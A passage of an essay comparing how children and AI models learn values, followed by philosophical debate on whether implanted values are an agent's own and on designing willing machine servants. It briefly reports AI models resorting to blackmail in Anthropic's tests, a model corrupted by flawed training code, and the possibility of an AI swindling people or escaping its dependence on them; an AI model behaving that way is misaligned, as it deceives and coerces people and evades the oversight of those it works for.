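Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, a figure Patel cites in the Karpathy interview. Counting each token as a word, a child who heard 20,000 words a day would need around two million years to hear that many. But by Patel's estimate, the 70-billion-parameter version stores only about 0.07 bits per token of training text, compared with 320 kilobytes per token of the current conversation. Karpathy compares what the model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what it holds from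 the conversation to working memory. A few words from a parent can stay with a child for years, whereas an instruction in a conversation may strongly affect a model and then be lost when the conversation ends.

Children and networks also learn from different kinds of experience. Gopnik describes how her son, at two, banged a whole avocado, picked it up and turned it over, but ate very little of it. She suspects that such play is more systematic than it looks, and that children act on the world to find out how it works. A network in pretraining can't try anything, so it never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

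A short course of training can evidently redirect a model that already knows a great deal about people, so a machine does not need two million years of good upbringing. The advice that nearly eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's tests came to 3 million tokens, about 150 days of talk for the child in the example. Bad training can also be short, since 6,000 examples of flawed code were enough to corrupt GPT-4o.

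### Depending on others

Human children need care for an unusually long time, and Gopnik regards this as central to how they learn. This dependence also gives parents much of their influence. A small child can't leave, needs her parents' goodwill and usually loves them, so their disapproval matters to her. Kochanska's finding about fearless children suggests that attachment can support a conscience even when mild discipline fails to.

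An AI depends on people too. Stinson lists electricity, servers, software updates and people to mine metals among its needs. She argues that an AI that needs human labour must secure people's cooperation, and so must understand their goals and values. But an AI could also use that understanding to swindle people. And an agent that depends on people has a reason to escape that dependence, as Byrnes's example of the robot with a low battery showed.

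A child's dependence differs from a machine's because it comes with affection, and because she later lives among people about as powerful as she is, so she still benefits from returning kindness. A machine that became more powerful than its makers might have neither reason to stay kind. Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts avoids this particular problem by putting the machine in the mother's role. The difference between children and machines undermines the hope that a machine will learn to care about people by depending on them, but it isn't a reason to reject instilling that care in some other way.

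Gopnik and Patel would both accept that upbringing doesn't fully determine the result. Patel suggested to Sutton that people could aim to give AI what they try to give their children, such as honesty and a readiness to refuse harmful requests, without planning its whole future. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everybody shares. He thought it reasonable to teach general principles, but expected the children to come up with values their parents find strange.

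### Explanation and drill

Children and machines seem alike in how they respond to reasons. Giving Parke's boys a reason strengthened the rule, and ethical reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more than examples of the right action alone. Anthropic already acts on this by explaining its reasoning throughout Claude's constitution. It wants Claude to understand the reasons and ideally agree with them, and to find good actions in situations that no rule covers.

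The likeness could come from a shared mechanism, but a simpler explanation is that a reason can carry far more information than a blow, which was Turing's point about "Casabianca". Suppose a boy is scolded for touching a blue glass vase on a high shelf. The rule might concern blue things, glass things, vases, things on high shelves, or any combination of these, which makes 15 possible rules. More scoldings would slowly rule some of them out, but "It might break" points to the right one at once. Any learner that understands that sentence would benefit, whether child or machine.

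In Hoffman's theory, an explanation also turns a child's distress into guilt. The Claude experiments didn't require distress. Parke's results don't seem to require it either, because a warning that a toy might break isn't about anyone's feelings. Information may therefore be enough for short-term obedience in both children and machines, and guilt may matter only for the conscience that Hoffman was trying to explain.

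Another difference is that the boys heard a reason from an adult, while Claude learned to produce reasons itself, often as advice to someone else. The closest human equivalent would be an older child who has to explain a rule to a younger one. A model may also connect good reasons with good conduct because the people and characters in its training text do, in which case it would be imitating the effect that explanations have on humans.

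Researchers could distinguish between some of these possibilities by training copies of a model on the same right actions but with different reasons for them. If irrelevant reasons worked as well as relevant ones, the benefit would probably come from learning to be the kind of character who gives reasons. If only relevant reasons worked, that would favour the information account. Even that result would show only that children and machines both use the information. It wouldn't show whether a machine has anything like the guilt that keeps a child from pushing the same boy again.

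## Whether it matters if a value was learned or imposed

Parents and developers both pass on values that the child or machine did not choose. A value can be both learned and imposed, so the fact that a child or machine learned it does not show that passing it on was harmless. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, takes an example from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state shows flowers to babies of the Delta caste and then gives them electric shocks. The babies learn from this painful experience to hate nature, an aversion the state imposes because it wants them to work in factories.

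The origin of a value might affect how the agent behaves, whether the value is the agent's own, and whether the person who gave the agent that value has wronged it. It may matter for one of these and not for another. Even if the Deltas avoid flowers as reliably as people who simply dislike flowers, the state may still have wronged the Deltas by giving them that aversion.

### Two agents in the same state

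Suppose two robots have exactly the same internal state. One learned to avoid fire from a hundred burns, and a technician installed the aversion in the other this morning. If they then meet the same situations, they will act alike, because a past burn can affect what a robot does now only through its lasting effects. (If their choices are partly random, each choice will have the same probability for both.) On this argument, an aversion's history helps predict behaviour only as evidence of the agent's present state.

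That state includes much more than the aversion itself. Suppose a robot estimates the value of entering a burning corridor as the average outcome of its visits, and also keeps a count of them. After 99 visits with an outcome of −9 each, its estimate is −9 and its count is 99. A technician writes −9 into a second robot that has never been there, so its count is 0. Both robots stay out. Then somebody puts out the fire and pushes each robot through the corridor once, with an outcome of 0. The first robot's estimate rises only to −8.91, because the new visit is one of a hundred in the average. The second robot's estimate rises to 0, because this is its only recorded visit. If the technician had also changed the count to 99, nobody could tell from the robots' later behaviour which one had been burned.

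Nobody can read the whole state of a brain or a large network, so how it was trained remains useful evidence about its values. Suppose one training method produces an honest model 90% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. Honest models always pass a certain test, and dishonest ones pass it 20% of the time. A model that passes is then 98% likely to be honest if it came from the first method, but only 83% likely if it came from the second. Someone who could read honesty directly from the network would not need to know the method, but until that is possible the method matters, because models that do equally well on a test can generalize differently.

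The argument leaves open whether a brief intervention could produce the same state as long learning. In a computer program it can, because the program can be copied. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which takes less than three minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second. The copy behaves like the original without any training of its own, but somebody had to train the original. Without a trained model to copy, an engineer would have to know what to set all 70 billion parameters to, and the only practical way to find out is to train a network. Editing a single concept is also quick, but it usually leaves out whatever else the agent would have learned along with it.

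Nobody can copy a brain. The mice with an implanted aversion avoided the smell much as ordinarily trained mice did, but similar behaviour on one test is weak evidence that the two groups' brains were in the same state.

The argument also assumes that the two agents have the same surroundings, but an agent's history affects its surroundings too. An owner who knows that a technician installed a robot's aversion may trust the robot less, and the robot may read about the installation in its own maintenance log. The two robots would then start to behave differently.

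### Ann and Beth

The best-known case about whether a person's values are her own comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same university. Ann works extremely hard and, after years of reflection, values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has also reflected on her values, but she cares more about other things and works less. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The next day Beth wants to work as hard as Ann does, and she endorses her new priorities when she reflects on them.

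On the historical view of autonomy, Beth's new values are not her own because of how she got them. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a number of authors think autonomy depends on more than a person's current state of mind. Weimer (2009) explains two central conditions of Mele's version in *Beyond History*. A person is compelled to have a value if she got it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and if she is "practically unable to shed" it as a result. Beth meets both conditions. The brainwashers never gave her a chance to assess the change, and she now judges everything else by the values they gave her. Ann may be just as unable to stop loving her work, but she came to love it by using her own judgement.

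John Christman proposed a different historical test in 1991. Under it, a value is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved, and her approval does not come from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. The old Beth would presumably have objected to the brainwashers. Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on how she came to hold it. Weimer suspects that this version can't distinguish Ann from Beth, because the person's reaction depends on her present state of mind. The new Beth, for example, might learn about the brainwashers and feel grateful for the articles she has written since.

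Weimer uses another of Mele's cases to argue that a person must also keep some control over her values, however she acquired them. In this case, an addiction researcher called Alice deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous but can't get rid of the craving, so she no longer controls a desire that she chose to develop.

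On Harry Frankfurt's structural view, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on her present attitudes, including her desires about her desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to give in to that craving. A desire is fully a person's own when she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. An addict who has resigned himself to his craving doesn't meet this condition, but Beth does, and Frankfurt accepts this result. He writes that a manipulator can give somebody "a new character", and that the person is then responsible for what she does with it. Nobody controls the circumstances that form them, and Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference whether those circumstances include another person's plans.

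The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* illustrates the dispute with everyday properties. An object's weight depends only on how the object is now, whereas a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. An identical burn from a lamp would hurt as much and heal as fast, but it wouldn't be a sunburn. Whether a value is the agent's own could likewise depend on history even if the agent's behaviour doesn't, so the same-state argument can't settle the question of ownership.

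Some defenders of the structural view try to avoid Frankfurt's conclusion by finding something Beth lacks now. David Shoemaker suggests that people under mind control can't critically reflect on their implanted values. Weimer replies that the brainwashers needn't remove that ability. They can make the new values so central that Beth uses them to judge other things instead of questioning them.

Frankfurt's view is harder to accept when the implanted values are evil. A review of Alfred Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents: A Window to Moral Responsibility* describes a case in which neuroscientists give a woman called Sally the values of a man called Chuck. Each then murders an innocent person. Mele holds Chuck responsible but not Sally, and most people would probably agree.

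One doubt about such cases is that Beth isn't in quite the same state as Ann, since she may remember having other interests last week. In *Natural Freedom*, Dennett objects more generally that Mele's thought experiments depend on "mere logical or conceptual possibility". If nobody could transfer a person's values overnight, intuitions about Beth may not be reliable. This objection has less force for machines, because people can copy them. Another doubt is that readers may be reacting to the dean destroying the old Beth's values, and not to whether the new values belong to the new Beth.

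### Agents without a past

An agent that starts out fully formed has no earlier values for anyone to destroy. Philosophers call such imaginary beings instant agents. The most famous is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by chance, turns a dead tree near him into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate then goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise Davidson's friends.

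If Davidson hated cruelty, Swampman will behave as though he does too. On Frankfurt's view, this aversion is as much Swampman's own as it was Davidson's. The historical view is less clear, because nothing bypassed Swampman's capacities for control (he had none before the lightning struck), but he has also never had a chance to examine his values. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, mention Michael McKenna's thesis that free and responsible actions must come from values the agent has had an opportunity to assess, which would count against Swampman. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* describes a weaker requirement, that the agent have a history without severe manipulation or anything else that defeats responsibility. Swampman would presumably meet it after a few minutes in which nothing of that kind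 happened to him.

Davidson used the Swampman case differently, to argue that a person's thoughts get their content partly from past dealings with the things they are about, so Swampman at first has no thoughts. If that is right, Swampman can't at first have an aversion to cruelty, because he can't think about cruelty. A copied language model is in a better position, because its internal states come from the original's training and not from chance.

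In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen uses another duplicate to argue that origin doesn't affect autonomy. Suppose that in the distant future natural selection has produced people who don't enjoy tobacco and have a strong desire to do art or science. The Person-o-Matic, Petersen's imagined machine for building people to order, makes a molecular duplicate of one of them today. Petersen finds it very odd to say that the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't. He suspects that people who say so are thinking of brainwashing, where somebody already has contrary desires.

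The example is persuasive against the idea that a designer's involvement always makes an agent less free, since the evolved person didn't choose her desires either. But it doesn't refute the historical view, because exact duplicates can still differ in properties that depend on their history, as the two burns do.

### Values from an ordinary upbringing

Children don't consent to their upbringing, so if people owned only the values they had agreed to acquire, nobody would own any. Mele's conditions avoid this result because people can later give up much of what their parents taught them. The girl whose father warned her about the stove can learn to cook and lose most of her fear. If her parents had also taught her that doubting them was unforgivable, she might be unable to give up that belief or anything that depended on it.

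Christman's 1991 test also allows for ordinary upbringing, since most adults can approve of having been warned about stoves. But they judge their upbringing by standards they learned from it. A woman whose parents raised her to revere them may approve of everything they did. The test discounts her approval only if it comes from a lack of rationality or self-awareness, and she may be as rational and self-aware as most people.

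The requirement that people assess their values faces a similar problem with their first values. A child can assess a value only by some standard, and she can't have assessed all her standards beforehand. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* therefore suggests combining a historical requirement for developed agents with a non-historical account of toddlers and others who are just starting out. Mele has also compared instant agents with ordinary children, asking how a child first becomes responsible for what she does.

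The structural view can easily explain why we treat toddlers differently, but it is harder for it to explain why bad childhoods matter. The philosopher Gary Watson discussed the real case of Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys with extreme callousness and whose life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and detention. Watson observed that people who learn about this history feel ambivalent about blaming Harris, though he didn't claim that it made Harris incapable of responsible action. A defender of the structural view can say that Harris's history is evidence of some present impairment, just as the same-state argument treats history as evidence. But that wouldn't explain any ambivalence that remained if psychologists examined Harris and found no impairment.

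The historical view is more convincing about Beth and Sally, while the structural view works better for agents with little or no past. For ordinary children, the best test for telling teaching from brainwashing may be whether the child can still examine and reject what she learned. This depends on her present abilities as well as her past, and it comes in degrees.

### Designing a willing servant

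Somebody may have wronged an agent by giving it a value, even if that value is fully the agent's own. Philosophers who discuss this for machines often focus on machine servants. They assume future machines with moral status, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake. Bales notes that many people think it unlikely that current AI systems have moral status.

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building robots that are persons and are designed to want to do tasks humans find unpleasant. He considers it uncontroversially wrong to force them to work, or to change an existing person's desires against that person's will. He would therefore condemn Beth's dean but not the maker of a robot that has wanted to do laundry from the start.

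Followers of Immanuel Kant say that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Petersen replies that if a robot that loves doing laundry is capable of autonomy, letting it do laundry respects its own aims, and if it isn't, using it is no worse than using a washing machine. In *Designing People to Serve*, he adds that the robot should be able to reason its way out of its love of laundry, and that making it continue after that would be wrong. He also thinks that if people stopped wearing clothes, they would owe the robot some clothes dirtied just so it could wash them.

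An obvious objection is that a life spent doing laundry is worse than a robot sculptor's life. Petersen answers that the laundry robot could never have been the sculptor, because a robot with such different desires would have been a different individual. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. He accepts that an act can be wrong without harming anyone if it produces less well-being than an alternative. If the sculptor's life would contain 10 units of well-being and the launderer's 6, making the launderer instead of the sculptor produces 4 fewer units, but making both produces 6 more than making the sculptor alone. Petersen sees nothing wrong with adding a worthwhile life, even if it isn't the best one possible. He admits, though, that he sometimes still feels that something here is "ethically fishy".

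Schwitzgebel and Garza think he has overlooked self-respect. In their example, taken from Douglas Adams's science fiction, a talking cow wants diners to eat it. The cow is happy to die, but it treats its life as less important than somebody's dinner, even though by assumption it deserves as much moral consideration as the diners. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers and propose that any AI with human-level moral status should have an appropriate appreciation of its own value.

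Petersen defends servitude, not suicide, but Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that servants tend to die earlier than their masters. They add that a servant that adopts all its owner's desires has trouble thinking for itself. In their example, a robot butler called Robo-Jeeves has to follow its owner's preferences even if the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the owner dies, Robo-Jeeves has to reorganise its desires suddenly and radically, whereas the owner's desires would change much less if Robo-Jeeves broke down.

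Schwitzgebel and Garza find it harder to say what is wrong with Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off on a three-day dive into the Sun. It joyfully gives its life for valuable science, so it doesn't obviously lack self-respect. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with loving robot parents, goes to school, and slowly decides to become a solar scientist. By the time Second Probe dives into the Sun, it may be identical to Sun Probe except in its memories. They think Second Probe owns its choice more fully because it had time to weigh other values. They conclude that designers should give any AI with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

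The main objection to this proposal is that it could be dangerous. Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that an AI with unpredictable values might be less useful than one with fixed values, and a greater risk to human existence. They suggest that it may be wise never to build an AI sophisticated enough to deserve this freedom, but insist that anyone who does build one owes it that freedom.

Bales argues that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy even under ideal conditions. His imagined servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. But they have no desires unrelated to serving, so a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares them to a wife in an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Her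 devotion seems to show a lack of self-respect, and the servants are even more devoted than she is.

Bales also objects to how the servant gets its desires. He thinks an outside influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for that person's agency, and that designing someone as a tool shows such a lack of respect. This objection wouldn't apply to Swampman, because lightning can't show disrespect.

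The most serious objection to Bales comes from the nonidentity problem, since a happy servant is no worse off than if nobody had made it. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order while she is away from the table, even if the new dish is just as good for her. The servant's case is rather different, because the wife had already made a choice for him to override. Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery is closer. Most people would condemn the couple even if the child's life were worth living. But slavery frustrates an ordinary slave's desires, while serving doesn't frustrate a willing servant's, so someone who agrees with Petersen could condemn the couple and still defend making the servant.

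Bales's case also relies on assumptions he calls controversial. He assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships, which Frankfurt would reject. His objection to the servant's desires also assumes that autonomy limits what a person can want. He worries that he may be projecting human concerns onto machines, although he doubts it.

An aversion to hurting people is a much smaller imposition than a life of service. Bales doesn't think designers impair a machine's autonomy merely by choosing some of its desires. He suspects that a machine can be autonomous if its makers choose its goals for the sake of its flourishing and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. Schwitzgebel and Garza oppose giving a machine unchangeable values without a chance to explore others, but they are unsure whether that chance should extend to abhorrent ones. They point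 out that parents face the same difficulty when deciding whether to forbid their children to explore Nazi ideas or only strongly discourage it.
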